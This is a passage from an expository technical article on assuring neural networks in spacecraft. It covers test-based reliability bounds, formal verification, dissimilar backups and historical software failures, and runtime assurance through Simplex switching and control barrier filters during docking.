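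The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. DIMES, the Mars landing system, was required to give a wrong speed in fewer than 0.1% of cases, so it would need roughly that many trials if they were the only evidence. The method is practical for modest targets like this, but it would not have been for the Ares I target of one false abort in a million flights, since 2,000 clean runs support a bound of only about 1 in 670.

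Aviation authorities often look for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion per hour. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 342 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody could establish such rates by testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers begin with no opinion about the failure rate and then see *T* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 1,000 is one half. To justify a much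 higher probability from the same test, engineers would need some other reason for confidence.

The trials also have to be independent and representative. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 3,000 in 100 seconds of descent, but they all show the same ground under the same sun. If the network cannot cope with that sun angle, it will fail on most of the pictures, so the descent is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Simulation can supply more variety, but the bound then applies to the network's performance in the simulator. When engineers train a network on simulated pictures and test it on others from the same program, an error in the way the program draws shadows will affect both sets, and the tests will not reveal it. NASA's handbook calls for validation with data beyond the training and test sets.

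One failure in the trials raises the bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, and engineers will usually want to correct the fault. In ordinary code they can change one function, repeat the tests that depend on it, and argue that earlier results for the rest still hold. Retraining a network, however, can change every weight, including those behind answers that used to be right, so strictly the count of failure-free trials starts again from zero.

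### What a proof can cover

Formal verification proves a property for every input in a range, however many there are. For the docking network, the property is that the score is positive whenever the ship is too fast. A solver can treat each neuron as either on (above zero) or off, which gives four cases, and in each case the score is a simple sum. If only the margin neuron is on, the score is speed minus distance, so the property holds. If both are on, the score is 60 minus speed minus distance, which is zero or negative when speed and distance add up to 60 or more. The solver returns a counterexample, such as 55 cm/s at 10 metres, which reveals the fault that the three tests missed. If the engineers restrict the claim to speeds up to 30 cm/s, the solver proves it. They must then ensure by some other means that the ship never goes faster, or that something else takes over if it does.

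The difficulty is the number of cases. 300 neurons can be on or off in 2<sup>300</sup> patterns, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Solvers rule out most of these without checking each one. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks had five inputs and 300 neurons. Cofer reports that Marabou, the successor to their solver, has since found a real fault of this kind in a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

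A faster approach calculates limits on each neuron and carries them forward through the network. For the docking network at distances up to 10 metres and speeds from 20 to 40 cm/s, the margin neuron lies between 10 and 40 and the high-speed neuron between 0 and 10, so the score lies between −10 and 40. The ship brakes at every point in this range, but these limits don't prove it, because they combine the lowest margin with the highest speed, which cannot occur together. If engineers divide the speed range at 30 and 35 cm/s and repeat the calculation for each part, the lower limit on the score is above zero every time, which proves that the ship brakes. Such methods never prove anything false about the network they analyse, but they can fail to prove something true, and dividing the range takes time.

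With such methods, tools like α,β-CROWN can handle some image networks with millions of weights. What they usually prove about them is local robustness, which Goodloe defines for a network *N*, an input *x*<sub>0</sub> and a small distance *δ*:

for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖ ≤ *δ*, *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*<sub>0</sub>)

Robustness here means that no small change to a given picture alters the network's answer. This is useful because networks can be sensitive to changes too slight for a person to see. But the proof covers only that picture and its near neighbours, and the original answer may be wrong. A robust network can keep classifying a boulder as safe ground under every small change to the pixels. Goodloe suggests that researchers keep verifying the same few properties because they know of few that anyone can state precisely.

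A network that steers also changes its own future inputs, so engineers want to check its behavior over many commands. A tool can calculate every state the craft might reach after one command, then repeat the calculation from those states for each later command. Any overestimate compounds, so if the calculated range grows 10% too wide at each step, it is about 117 times too wide after 50 steps. One benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a regular competition for verification tools, is to show that a cruise-control network with 100 neurons in five layers avoids a collision for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. The network gives a new command every tenth of a second. A proof covering about five seconds could be enough for the last seconds of a docking. An approach lasting an hour would need a different argument, such as a proof that the craft can never leave a safe set of states once inside.

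Engineers must also show that the proof applies to the network that flies. A flight computer may store rounded weights to save memory, and a score very close to zero could then change sign.

Cofer, of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, thought in 2023 that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could eventually meet even aviation's highest level of assurance. His examples of simpler uses include fuel measurement and collision avoidance, where engineers already have conventional methods and use a network to save memory or computing time. He did not expect large vision networks to meet the objectives yet. But engineers have the most reason to want networks for vision, because the conventional alternatives are weakest there.

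### Ordinary software is not proved correct either

An engineer who favours networks can fairly reply that this is a double standard. Full MC/DC does not prove that a program is correct, since the requirement may be wrong or two correct parts may interact badly. Both 1993 papers on the limits of testing were about conventional software. NASA's human-rating rules require protection against hazardous software, however carefully it was written. A simple network even has some advantages. It performs the same number of calculations on every input, so its running time is easy to predict, and it needs none of the recursion or changing memory use that safety guidelines restrict.

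The stronger objection to large trained networks is that engineers have much less evidence for trusting them beyond test results. That nobody can prove them safe is a bad reason to reject them. The other evidence matters because Littlewood and Strigini's result means that a clean test record is worth much more to someone who already has good reason to trust the design. In ordinary software, those reasons come from reading the code against the requirements, investigating gaps in coverage, and limiting each change to a small part of the program. Each can expose a fault that no test happened to trigger. With a large network, engineers lose most of these reasons and have to rely far more on tests, which are weakest at the failure rates required.

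The size of the loss depends on the task. For the docking rule it is large and unnecessary, because one line of ordinary code is enough and anyone can check it. For finding boulders, a conventional program might look for dark patches of a certain size and shape, using thresholds that an engineer adjusted until the results looked right. Reviewers could trace each threshold to a decision, but not to a definition of a boulder. The evidence for either program would come mainly from pictures, and if the network missed fewer rocks in a fair test, it would be hard to justify choosing the conventional program because its code was easier to read.

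Goodloe advises using learned components where engineers have what he calls an actionable specification, one precise enough to test or prove. Without one, they may still be able to specify the system around the component. For example, nobody can specify exactly how a picture of the docking port should look, but the speed limit on the approach applies whether or not the network interprets the picture correctly. A few lines of conventional code can enforce that limit, given separate measurements of distance and speed.

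NASA's current guidance leaves the decision to the project and its reviewers. According to the handbook topic on AI, no provable means yet exists to certify AI for safety-critical roles, and projects should not use it in those roles unless the appropriate authority approves a documented safety case. But the same page allows AI in safety-critical code if the project has vetted its plan for development, training and testing, and can explain why it is using AI and whether anything will check the AI's actions before they take effect. Since 100% MC/DC means so little for a network, a reviewer who accepts a network will rely on other evidence, and probably in large part on whether there is an independent check on its actions.

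## Independent backups and how they have failed

The usual independent check on flight software is a backup that can take over from it. How much a backup protects depends on what it shares with the system it replaces. The two may share a design, a sensor, a written requirement or a mistaken assumption about the flight. Engineers have decades of experience with backups for conventional software, and much of it applies to learned components.

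### Copies, dissimilar backups and safe mode

Similar redundancy means running several copies of one design, which protects against parts that break at random. Suppose each of three identical computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking during a flight, and the spacecraft acts on any output that at least two of them agree on. The vote fails if two or more break, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. If all three also share a software error that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising during the flight, the total chance of failure rises to about 103 in a million. The software error would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate protections, and adding a fourth copy would not help because it would contain the same error.

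Redundant computers can also disagree when none of them is faulty. While technicians were fuelling a Space Shuttle in 2008, its four main computers each reached a different result because a cracked diode in another unit was sending each of them a different signal. *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) includes this among its historical cases.

Dissimilar redundancy, in which the backup has a different design, can survive an error in the primary's design. Fault protection is a broader term for the hardware and software that detect faults and respond to them. It can respond by switching to a backup, which continues the primary's task, or by entering safe mode, in which the craft stops the task and waits for help. Safe mode often runs a reduced part of the primary software, so it may still contain the error that caused the fault.

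### Four backups in service

The Shuttle's four main computers ran identical software. Its designers at first planned no backup for that software, but a review panel objected before the first glide tests. Chevers reports in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the panel worried about the complicated scheme for keeping the computers in step and the lack of the direct manual control that Apollo crews had. In a companion paper, Humphrey and Price estimate that testing every combination of branches in the primary software would have taken more than 10,000 years of computer time.

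NASA thought a second full version of the Shuttle's flight software would cost too much. It chose a smaller backup program, written by a different contractor in a different place, that could get the Shuttle to a safe orbit or a landing. The backup ran on a fifth computer and followed the primary software's progress but sent it no data, so a faulty backup could not corrupt the primary. The crew had to engage the backup by hand, so it could help only with failures they could recognise in time.

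The two programs were less independent than they looked, because the backup's testers saved money by reusing data from the primary's tests. In one case the two programs agreed closely and both were wrong, and the engineers did more independent analysis after that. NASA had meant to remove the backup after the test flights, but kept it because the backup was still exposing errors in the primary software, at a rate that fell only gradually. No crew ever had to engage the backup in flight.

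ESA gave its Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), the cargo ship described earlier, a backup that acted by itself. Three identical computers flew the approach to the space station. A separate computer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit, compared the ship's position and the main computers' performance with stored limits. If it detected danger, it cut off the main system, backed the ship away from the station and pointed the solar panels at the Sun. The unit had its own software, batteries, sensors and thrusters, and shared only the propellant with the main system.

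ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) says the safing software has 15,000 lines, out of about a million on the whole ship. The developers kept it small so that they could test it thoroughly, and a separate company also checked it. It could be small because backing away is much simpler than docking. ESA tried the manoeuvre in space before the first ATV approached the station. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) describes a 200-second burn, followed by a lengthy recovery from the ship's "survival" mode.

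Orion also runs identical software on identical main computers. NASA's *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)* describes a backup with different hardware, a different operating system and a different compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions). Different people wrote the backup software, and it shares no software libraries with the primary. According to a NASA presentation, the backup is on standby during ascent, engine burns and re-entry, when the capsule may need a command before the primary software could restart. NASA says in its account of Artemis II that the backup takes over if all the flight computers fail completely. The crew can also take manual control at any time.

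The automated flight termination system on SpaceX's Falcon 9 destroys the rocket if it strays, but cannot fly it. The system is functionally independent of the rocket and has two units, either of which can act alone. Both run the same core software, with rules taken from those that human safety officers used. SpaceX ran the system in shadow mode for 13 flights, recording its decisions without letting it act on them, before putting it in charge of flight termination in February 2017. Prokop and colleagues give the required reliability as 99.9% with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, 13 clean flights alone would show only that the system fails in fewer than about one flight in five, so most of the evidence had to come from other sources.

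### Four failures of conventional software

Ariane 501, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996 with two identical units for measuring the rocket's motion, both running software from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, a value related to horizontal speed exceeded 32,767, the largest number its 16-bit storage could hold. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a fraction of a second later. The main computer then read a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up about two seconds later.

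The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that engineers had left the number unprotected because it could not grow that large on Ariane 4. The calculation served no purpose once Ariane 5 had left the ground. The designers had also assumed that a unit would fail only through a random hardware fault, in which case it makes sense to shut it down and switch to the copy. No person could have helped, because two seconds is barely enough time to react to an unexpected warning and neither unit was working.

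Remote Agent, a planning program, controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for a few days in May 1999. Operators gave it goals and it worked out the commands, using rules and models that engineers had written. Two years earlier, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center had formally checked part of the program with a tool that explores every order in which its tasks can run, and had found five errors. In flight, Remote Agent got stuck and failed to turn off the probe's ion engine. One task had checked for a change, found none and started waiting for a signal that had already arrived between the check and the wait. That task and another then waited for each other indefinitely.

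The team had found the same kind of error before the flight, but in a different part of the program. They had not formally checked the part that failed, and ground testing had never produced the timing that triggered the error. Controllers could step in because the probe was cruising and a longer burn did no harm. They stopped Remote Agent, and it completed its objectives in a later run that week.

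ESA's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars in October 2016. As it swung under its parachute, a sensor that measures rotation stuck at its maximum reading for longer than the engineers had expected. The software added up the false rotation and calculated that the lander was almost upside down. It then worked out the lander's height from the radar distance to the ground:

height = radar distance × cos(tilt)

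The tilt estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, which made its cosine negative and so made the calculated height negative. The software treated this as a landing. At an altitude of about 3.7 kilometres, it released the parachute, fired the thrusters for only three seconds and switched on equipment meant for the surface. The lander hit the ground roughly half a minute later.

The engineers had assumed that any such maximum reading would be brief, and nothing in the software rejected an impossible height. A radio signal to Earth took nearly ten minutes, so controllers could not have intervened. Someone on board might have had time to restart the thrusters, but only if they had a height display that did not use the same calculation.

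Boeing's Starliner capsule flew to orbit without a crew in December 2019. It set its mission clock from the rocket's clock before that clock had the correct time. The capsule's clock was therefore 11 hours wrong, and its software had no way to check it. After separating from the rocket, the capsule did not start the burn it needed to reach its planned orbit, and it wasted propellant on small corrections to its orientation. Controllers on the ground were the backup, but they depended on a radio link that proved unreliable. They saw the problem and sent commands, which got through too late to save the visit to the space station.

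Jim Bridenstine, then NASA's Administrator, said astronauts on board could have taken over. During the flight, engineers also found an error that could have made the discarded service module hit the crew capsule, and they had time to correct it before the capsule returned.

### What NASA's record shows

In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop sorted 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. The 55 include Ariane 501 and Starliner, but not Remote Agent or Schiaparelli.

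| Question | Number of incidents, out of 55 |
|---|---|
| Did the software give wrong output or stop? | Wrong output 47; stopped or lagged badly 8 |
| Where did the error originate? | Code or logic 32; stored data 9; sensor input 8; commands 6 |
| Would more code have prevented it? | Yes 22 |
| Could a restart have cleared it? | Yes 4 |
| Was it a traditional programming mistake? | Yes 10 |
| Was the cause reasonably unknowable beforehand? | Yes 9 |

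Several of these answers are judgments made in hindsight. The list also covers only incidents that somebody documented and thought important, so it can't be used to estimate how often software fails. A computer that crashes and restarts without harm is unlikely to be on it. Even so, the imbalance between wrong output and silence matters for backups. A simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped, but detecting a wrong height requires a rough estimate of the correct one. Most failures of a network would be wrong outputs, because the same fixed calculation produces an answer whether or not the answer is right.

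None of the incidents came from a compiler, programming language, development tool or operating system. Prokop concludes that a backup with separate requirements and tests is more useful than one on a different platform. If the requirements never mention a negative height, two teams on two operating systems may both leave out the check. Orion's different compiler protects against a kind of failure that caused none of these incidents. Having different people write the backup may help more, depending on how much they relied on their own understanding of what the capsule must do.

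### Do separately written programs fail independently?

The chance that a primary and its backup both fail equals the product of their failure rates only if their failures are independent. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to separately write their own versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests.

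The researchers then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared 241 output values with those of a well-tested reference program, counting any difference as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates for independent failures. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

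One pair shows how strong the effect could be. Two programs from different universities failed 323 and 97 times in the million runs. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been

323 × 97 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.03

The students' programs failed together 94 times. Some students had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Different mistakes could also make programs fail together when the same difficult input triggered them.

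Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. They reported that identical faults were rare in their own experiment, which used a stricter process. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that their critics had counted identical faults rather than simultaneous failures, and had not tested for independence. They add that a NASA group had since tested for it with 20 programs, written using a process close to the one the critics preferred, and had also rejected independence. This is a strong answer to the claim that better methods would have removed the effect, though both experiments used small programs.

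Another objection depends on how the system is used. Knight and Leveson count it as a failure when three programs give three different wrong answers, because the system has not done its job. That is right for a lander about to touch down. But the voter can still detect that something is wrong, which is useful where stopping is safe, even if nobody knows which program is right. Swedish State Railways had a signalling system that turned the lights red whenever its two programs disagreed, and a cargo spacecraft can back away from a station.

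Backups still helped in the experiment. On average, a vote among three of the programs failed in about 40 runs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. That is roughly a 17-fold improvement, but the published failure counts imply that it would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They found 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points. Taking the majority vote of three programs still cut the average from 387 to 131 failures per million, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, and 10,296 of the trios contain at least two of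 those, which would outvote the third even if it failed. Much of the benefit therefore came from having good programs in the pool. Adding a weaker program can reduce reliability. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the best pair of AI models was 97% reliable, while the better model alone was 98% reliable.

### A conventional backup for a network

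A trained network and a conventional program differ more than two programs written by different students do. A mislabelled training picture or a mistyped line of code would affect only one of them. But both may use the same camera and the same definition of a safe landing site, and some scenes are likely to be hard for both.

Suppose a network misses 1% of boulders and a conventional detector misses 2%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same boulder once in 5,000. Now suppose that all the misses occur in the 10% of scenes with a low sun, where the network misses 10% and the conventional detector 20%. Their overall rates are unchanged, but together they miss

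0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

or one boulder in 500. That is ten times as many, even though their errors are independent within the difficult scenes. A radar that doesn't depend on sunlight might therefore make a better backup than a second camera program with a lower overall error rate.

The backup is easier to trust if it has a simpler job. During docking, a network could interpret the pictures and steer, while a small conventional program with its own rangefinder could back the ship away if necessary, much as on the ATV. Engineers could give that program the strict checks that mean little for the network. This arrangement is less useful for a lander choosing a landing site, because a backup that has to find boulders must solve the same problem that made engineers want a network.

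The backup also has to work from whatever state the network leaves the craft in. When engineers prepared the Shuttle's backup for orbital flights, they took its main test cases from the primary's tests. Very few of these began from highly abnormal conditions, although the crew would have engaged the backup only after a massive failure. The engineers later wrote roughly 100 harsher cases and combined them into 37 test runs. A network could leave a spacecraft pointing in a direction that no conventional pilot program would choose, so the tests of its backup need to include such states. Runtime assurance must also detect the bad output and switch to the backup while recovery is still possible.

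A primary system normally still needs its own checks even when it has a dissimilar backup. The aviation software standard DO-178C, which Prokop quotes, states that engineers usually cannot measure how dissimilar two programs are, so it treats dissimilarity mainly as extra protection for software that has already passed verification. A network that cannot meet the usual verification objectives would rely on its backup much more heavily than verified software does.

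### Two networks trained on the same data

A second network trained on the same pictures is a weaker form of protection. Using a different number of layers and different starting weights can remove some accidental errors, but both networks still learn the same labelling mistakes, and neither learns from kinds of scene missing from the data. The shared data has the same effect as a shared requirement in conventional software.

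Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give limits on what any voting rule can achieve. They define coverage as the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty as the share that all of them get right:

certainty ≤ reliability of the combined system ≤ coverage

Suppose two networks each miss 5 boulders out of 100, and 3 of those are the same boulders. At least one network finds 97 of the boulders (97% coverage), and both find 93 (93% certainty). No way of combining the two networks' detections can find more than 97. Accepting every detection from either network would find all 97, but would also let through every false alarm from either.

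Networks built by different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared AI models that answer questions in text. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. Text models are very different from boulder detectors, so these numbers do not apply to them, but they are a reason to measure shared errors in any pair of networks before relying on the pair.

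Training two networks on different data, labelled by different people, would make them more independent, as would giving them different sensors. Engineers can then count how often both fail on the same difficult scenes. But experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, as Butler and Finelli argued for conventional programs. If each network fails once in 1,000 landings and the failures are independent, both would fail together once in a million landings. Confirming that rate directly would take about three million trials without a joint failure, as many as a single system would need to support the same claim.

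## Runtime assurance with switches and filters

The Space Shuttle's crew had to engage their backup by hand, but the backup on ESA's cargo ship took over automatically. Runtime assurance generalizes the automatic approach. A trusted mechanism monitors an untrusted controller during operation and overrides or corrects it before the system breaks a safety limit. ESA's guidance on machine learning calls this kind of protection a safety cage. The method suits learned components because the safety argument depends on the trusted mechanism and the backup, so engineers do not have to explain how the network calculates its commands.

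### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes an early form of it for industrial control.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. Suppose programmers have a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow, simple one that they have proved correct. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the combination always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

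A thruster command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a single firing is correct. Sha's answer is to check where the command could lead. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted, can still keep the spacecraft safe. A decision module then repeats the same cycle throughout the flight:

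1. Sensors measure the spacecraft's state, such as its speed and its distance from a station.
2. The untrusted controller calculates a command. The fallback controller calculates one too, so that it is ready.
3. The decision module works out every state that the spacecraft could reach before the next check if the untrusted controller stayed in charge.
4. If all those states are recoverable, the untrusted controller keeps control. If even one is not, the fallback takes over.

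In step 3, "before the next check" has to include the time that the fallback would then need to take effect.

This rule keeps the spacecraft safe as long as it starts in the recoverable region. Each time the untrusted controller passes a check, it cannot take the spacecraft out of the region before the fallback's next opportunity to act. When it fails a check, the previous check has already guaranteed that the spacecraft will still be recoverable when the fallback takes effect, and the fallback can then keep it safe by the definition of the region. This argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its commands, so it would hold for a network with random weights.

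Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's group, treats Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older laws can handle.

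### When to switch during a docking

Suppose a network is steering a cargo ship towards a space station at 0.2 metres per second. As in the earlier docking examples, the thrusters can change the ship's speed by at most 0.02 metres per second each second. The fallback brakes as hard as it can until the ship stops. All distances run to a line just short of the station, which the ship may not cross until controllers clear it for contact. (The earlier speed rule would never allow 0.2 metres per second this close, but the higher speed makes the effect of delay easier to see.)

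If braking began immediately, the ship would need

*v*²/2*a* = 0.2²/(2 × 0.02) = 1.0 m

to stop, where *v* is its closing speed and *a* its maximum braking. But the total reaction delay is two seconds: up to one second until the next check, and another to measure the state, run the calculation and fire the thrusters. A faulty network could accelerate at full thrust throughout that time. The ship would then cover 0.44 metres and reach 0.24 metres per second, and would need another 1.44 metres to stop. The total is 1.88 metres, so the decision module has to switch once less than that remains.

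For any speed and any delay *τ*, the distance needed is

*v*²/2*a* + 2*vτ* + *aτ*²

The delay accounts for 0.88 of the 1.88 metres. Halving it to one second would reduce the total to 1.42 metres.

Suppose a check finds the ship 1.90 metres from the line, which is just enough for the network to keep control, and the ship begins to accelerate at that moment. One second later the ship is 1.69 metres from the line and moving at 0.22 metres per second. The formula requires 2.17 metres at that speed, so the decision module switches. The brakes take another second to act. By then the ship is 1.46 metres from the line and moving at 0.24 metres per second, and it stops two centimetres short of the line.

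If the ship could only coast during the delay, 1.4 metres would be enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that recovers some of the extra distance. It tests only the command the controller has issued, instead of every command it might issue, so a network that behaves well can go closer before it is overridden.

### Giving control back

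Designers need a rule for when the network may regain control after the fallback has taken over. If the decision module returns control as soon as the limit allows, a network that keeps accelerating will soon lose it again, and the thrusters will alternate between full acceleration and full braking. This alternation, called chattering, wastes propellant and wears out valves. A "latched" design keeps the fallback in charge until a further condition holds, such as that the ship has stopped or an operator has looked at the problem.

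In the original architecture, the fallback usually stayed in control permanently once it took over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan and colleagues described a system that returns control to a neural network controller once that is safe, and retrains the network on the situations in which it went wrong. They tested it in simulation on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's insulin.

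The safety proof holds for any controller, so it still holds after the network is retrained. But retraining could make the network worse at docking, and on a crewed spacecraft NASA might have to certify the network again.

Engineers can also leave the protection running while they first train a network, so that its early mistakes do no damage. But if the protection corrects an unsafe command and the training algorithm doesn't penalize it, nothing discourages the network from issuing such commands, and it may come to depend on the protection in flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to combine the protection with training as an open research question.

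### Correcting a command with a safety filter

A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible and otherwise leaves the network in control. For the docking, engineers can derive one from the stopping distance. Let *d* be the remaining distance and

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*

This is the distance that would be left if the ship braked fully now. At 2.0 metres and 0.2 metres per second, *h* is 1.0 metre. Ignoring delay for now, the ship is recoverable as long as *h* is not negative.

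Now let *u* be the closing acceleration that the network commands, which is positive if the ship speeds up and negative if it brakes. The remaining distance shrinks at the rate *v*, while the stopping distance grows at the rate *vu*/*a*. The margin *h* therefore changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a*

The filter's rule is that *h* may not shrink by more than a fixed fraction *γ* of its current value per second:

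−*v* − *vu*/*a* ≥ −*γh*

Solving this for *u*, for a ship that is moving towards the station, gives

*u* ≤ *a*(*γh*/*v* − 1)

As *h* gets smaller, it must shrink more slowly, so it can approach zero but never pass it. With *γ* at 0.1 per second and 2.0 metres left, the acceleration limit is 0.02 × (0.1 × 1.0/0.2 − 1), or −0.01 metres per second squared. The filter already commands braking at half strength, while the switch would not yet have triggered.

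| Distance left at 0.2 m/s (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Highest closing acceleration the filter allows (m/s²) | What the switch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.02 (full acceleration) | Leaves the network in control |
| 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | Leaves the network in control |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 (coasting) | Leaves the network in control |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.01 (half braking) | Leaves the network in control |
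| 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.012 | Hands over to full braking |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.02 (full braking) | Has already handed over |

If the network commands less acceleration than the limit, or brakes harder, the filter passes the command unchanged.

The choice of *γ* determines how early the filter intervenes. At 1 per second, the filter would let the ship coast at 0.2 metres per second until it was 1.2 metres from the line. That would interfere less with a good network, but the derivation assumes that commands take effect at once. With a two-second delay, braking would begin 0.8 metres from the line, and the ship needs a metre to stop. Engineers therefore have to choose a lower *γ*, add a margin, or apply the formula to the ship's predicted state at the end of the delay.

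The function *h* is an example of a control barrier function. Such a function is zero or positive throughout the safe region, and from every state in the region at least one command within the spacecraft's power satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *α* is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. In the docking, *α*(*h*) is *γh*, and full braking always satisfies the condition, because the limit on *u* never falls below −*a* while *h* is positive. With several thrusters and several hazards, the computer has to search for a suitable command. It minimises

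‖*u* − *u*<sub>network</sub>‖²

subject to one such condition for each hazard, so that the result is as close as possible to what the network commanded. Two hazards may require opposite commands, in which case no command satisfies both conditions. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a fallback controller for that case.

In tests on a version of the docking problem, with a controller that always commanded full acceleration towards the obstacle, both switches and filters kept the craft safe. The filters intervened more gradually and kept the craft slightly farther from the limit. Filters also run every day at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers upload their own code to drive small robots. Checking all that code in advance would be very hard, so a filter prevents collisions.

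Filters require more computation, however. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems with little computing power and little time, partly because a filter has to solve its minimisation problem again for every command. It also lists chattering as a weakness of filters, whereas Hobbs and colleagues credit filters with avoiding it. They could both be right, because a filter's commands vary smoothly in theory, but a flight computer updates them at intervals, and many spacecraft thrusters can only be on or off. Such a thruster would have to fire in pulses to brake at half strength.

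The choice also depends on which commands the engineers can access. If a network only chooses waypoints and another company's software fires the thrusters, a filter may have no access to the thruster commands. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that protection at the waypoint level tends to intervene more often than necessary and cannot directly limit quantities such as torque.

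### Finding the recoverable region

For the docking, engineers can use explicit monitoring, which means writing the recoverable region as a formula before the flight. The monitor then only has to plug in the current distance and speed, which takes little computing. But real spacecraft rotate, have many thrusters and approach stations with irregular shapes, and finding a formula that accounts for all of that may be impossible. Engineers can often find one for a smaller region that they know to be safe, but the monitor will then overrule the network in states from which the ship could have recovered.

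Implicit monitoring does its safety calculations in flight. Before accepting a command, the computer simulates what would happen if the fallback took over just afterwards, and accepts it only if the simulated path is safe. Stopping from 0.24 metres per second takes 12 seconds, so each check would simulate 12 seconds of braking. The path also has to end in a state where the ship can safely remain, because the simulation doesn't cover what happens after those 12 seconds.

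In one of Hobbs and colleagues' simulations, a 50-kilogram spacecraft had to stay at least 500 metres from another. Its fallback searched for a path to an orbit that would keep it at least that far away without any more thrust. The monitor overrode the main controller whenever the main controller's next command would have left no such path.

An implicit monitor can adapt to a new obstacle or a change in the ship's mass by changing the numbers in the simulation. But its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. It also calculates the path only at separate points, so the ship could still hit an antenna between two of them. The two approaches work well together, because a larger region calculated on the ground lets the computer in flight simulate a shorter path.

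### Five assumptions behind the guarantee

The monitor must be able to measure the hazard. During docking, distance and speed are enough to predict a collision. A monitor that had to keep a lander away from boulders would have to find them itself, which is also the difficulty with a conventional backup. Runtime assurance could stop the lander from descending too fast or tipping over, but it could not check the network's choice of landing site without a separate way of examining the ground. Even when a hazard is measurable, sensor errors can cause the monitor to make mistakes.

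The calculation may also omit some hazards. To brake, the cargo ship has to fire its thrusters towards the station, and the exhaust, which *h* does not account for, could damage a solar panel. Hobbs and colleagues call the missing property "innocuity", meaning that an intervention must not cause unacceptable harm elsewhere in the system.

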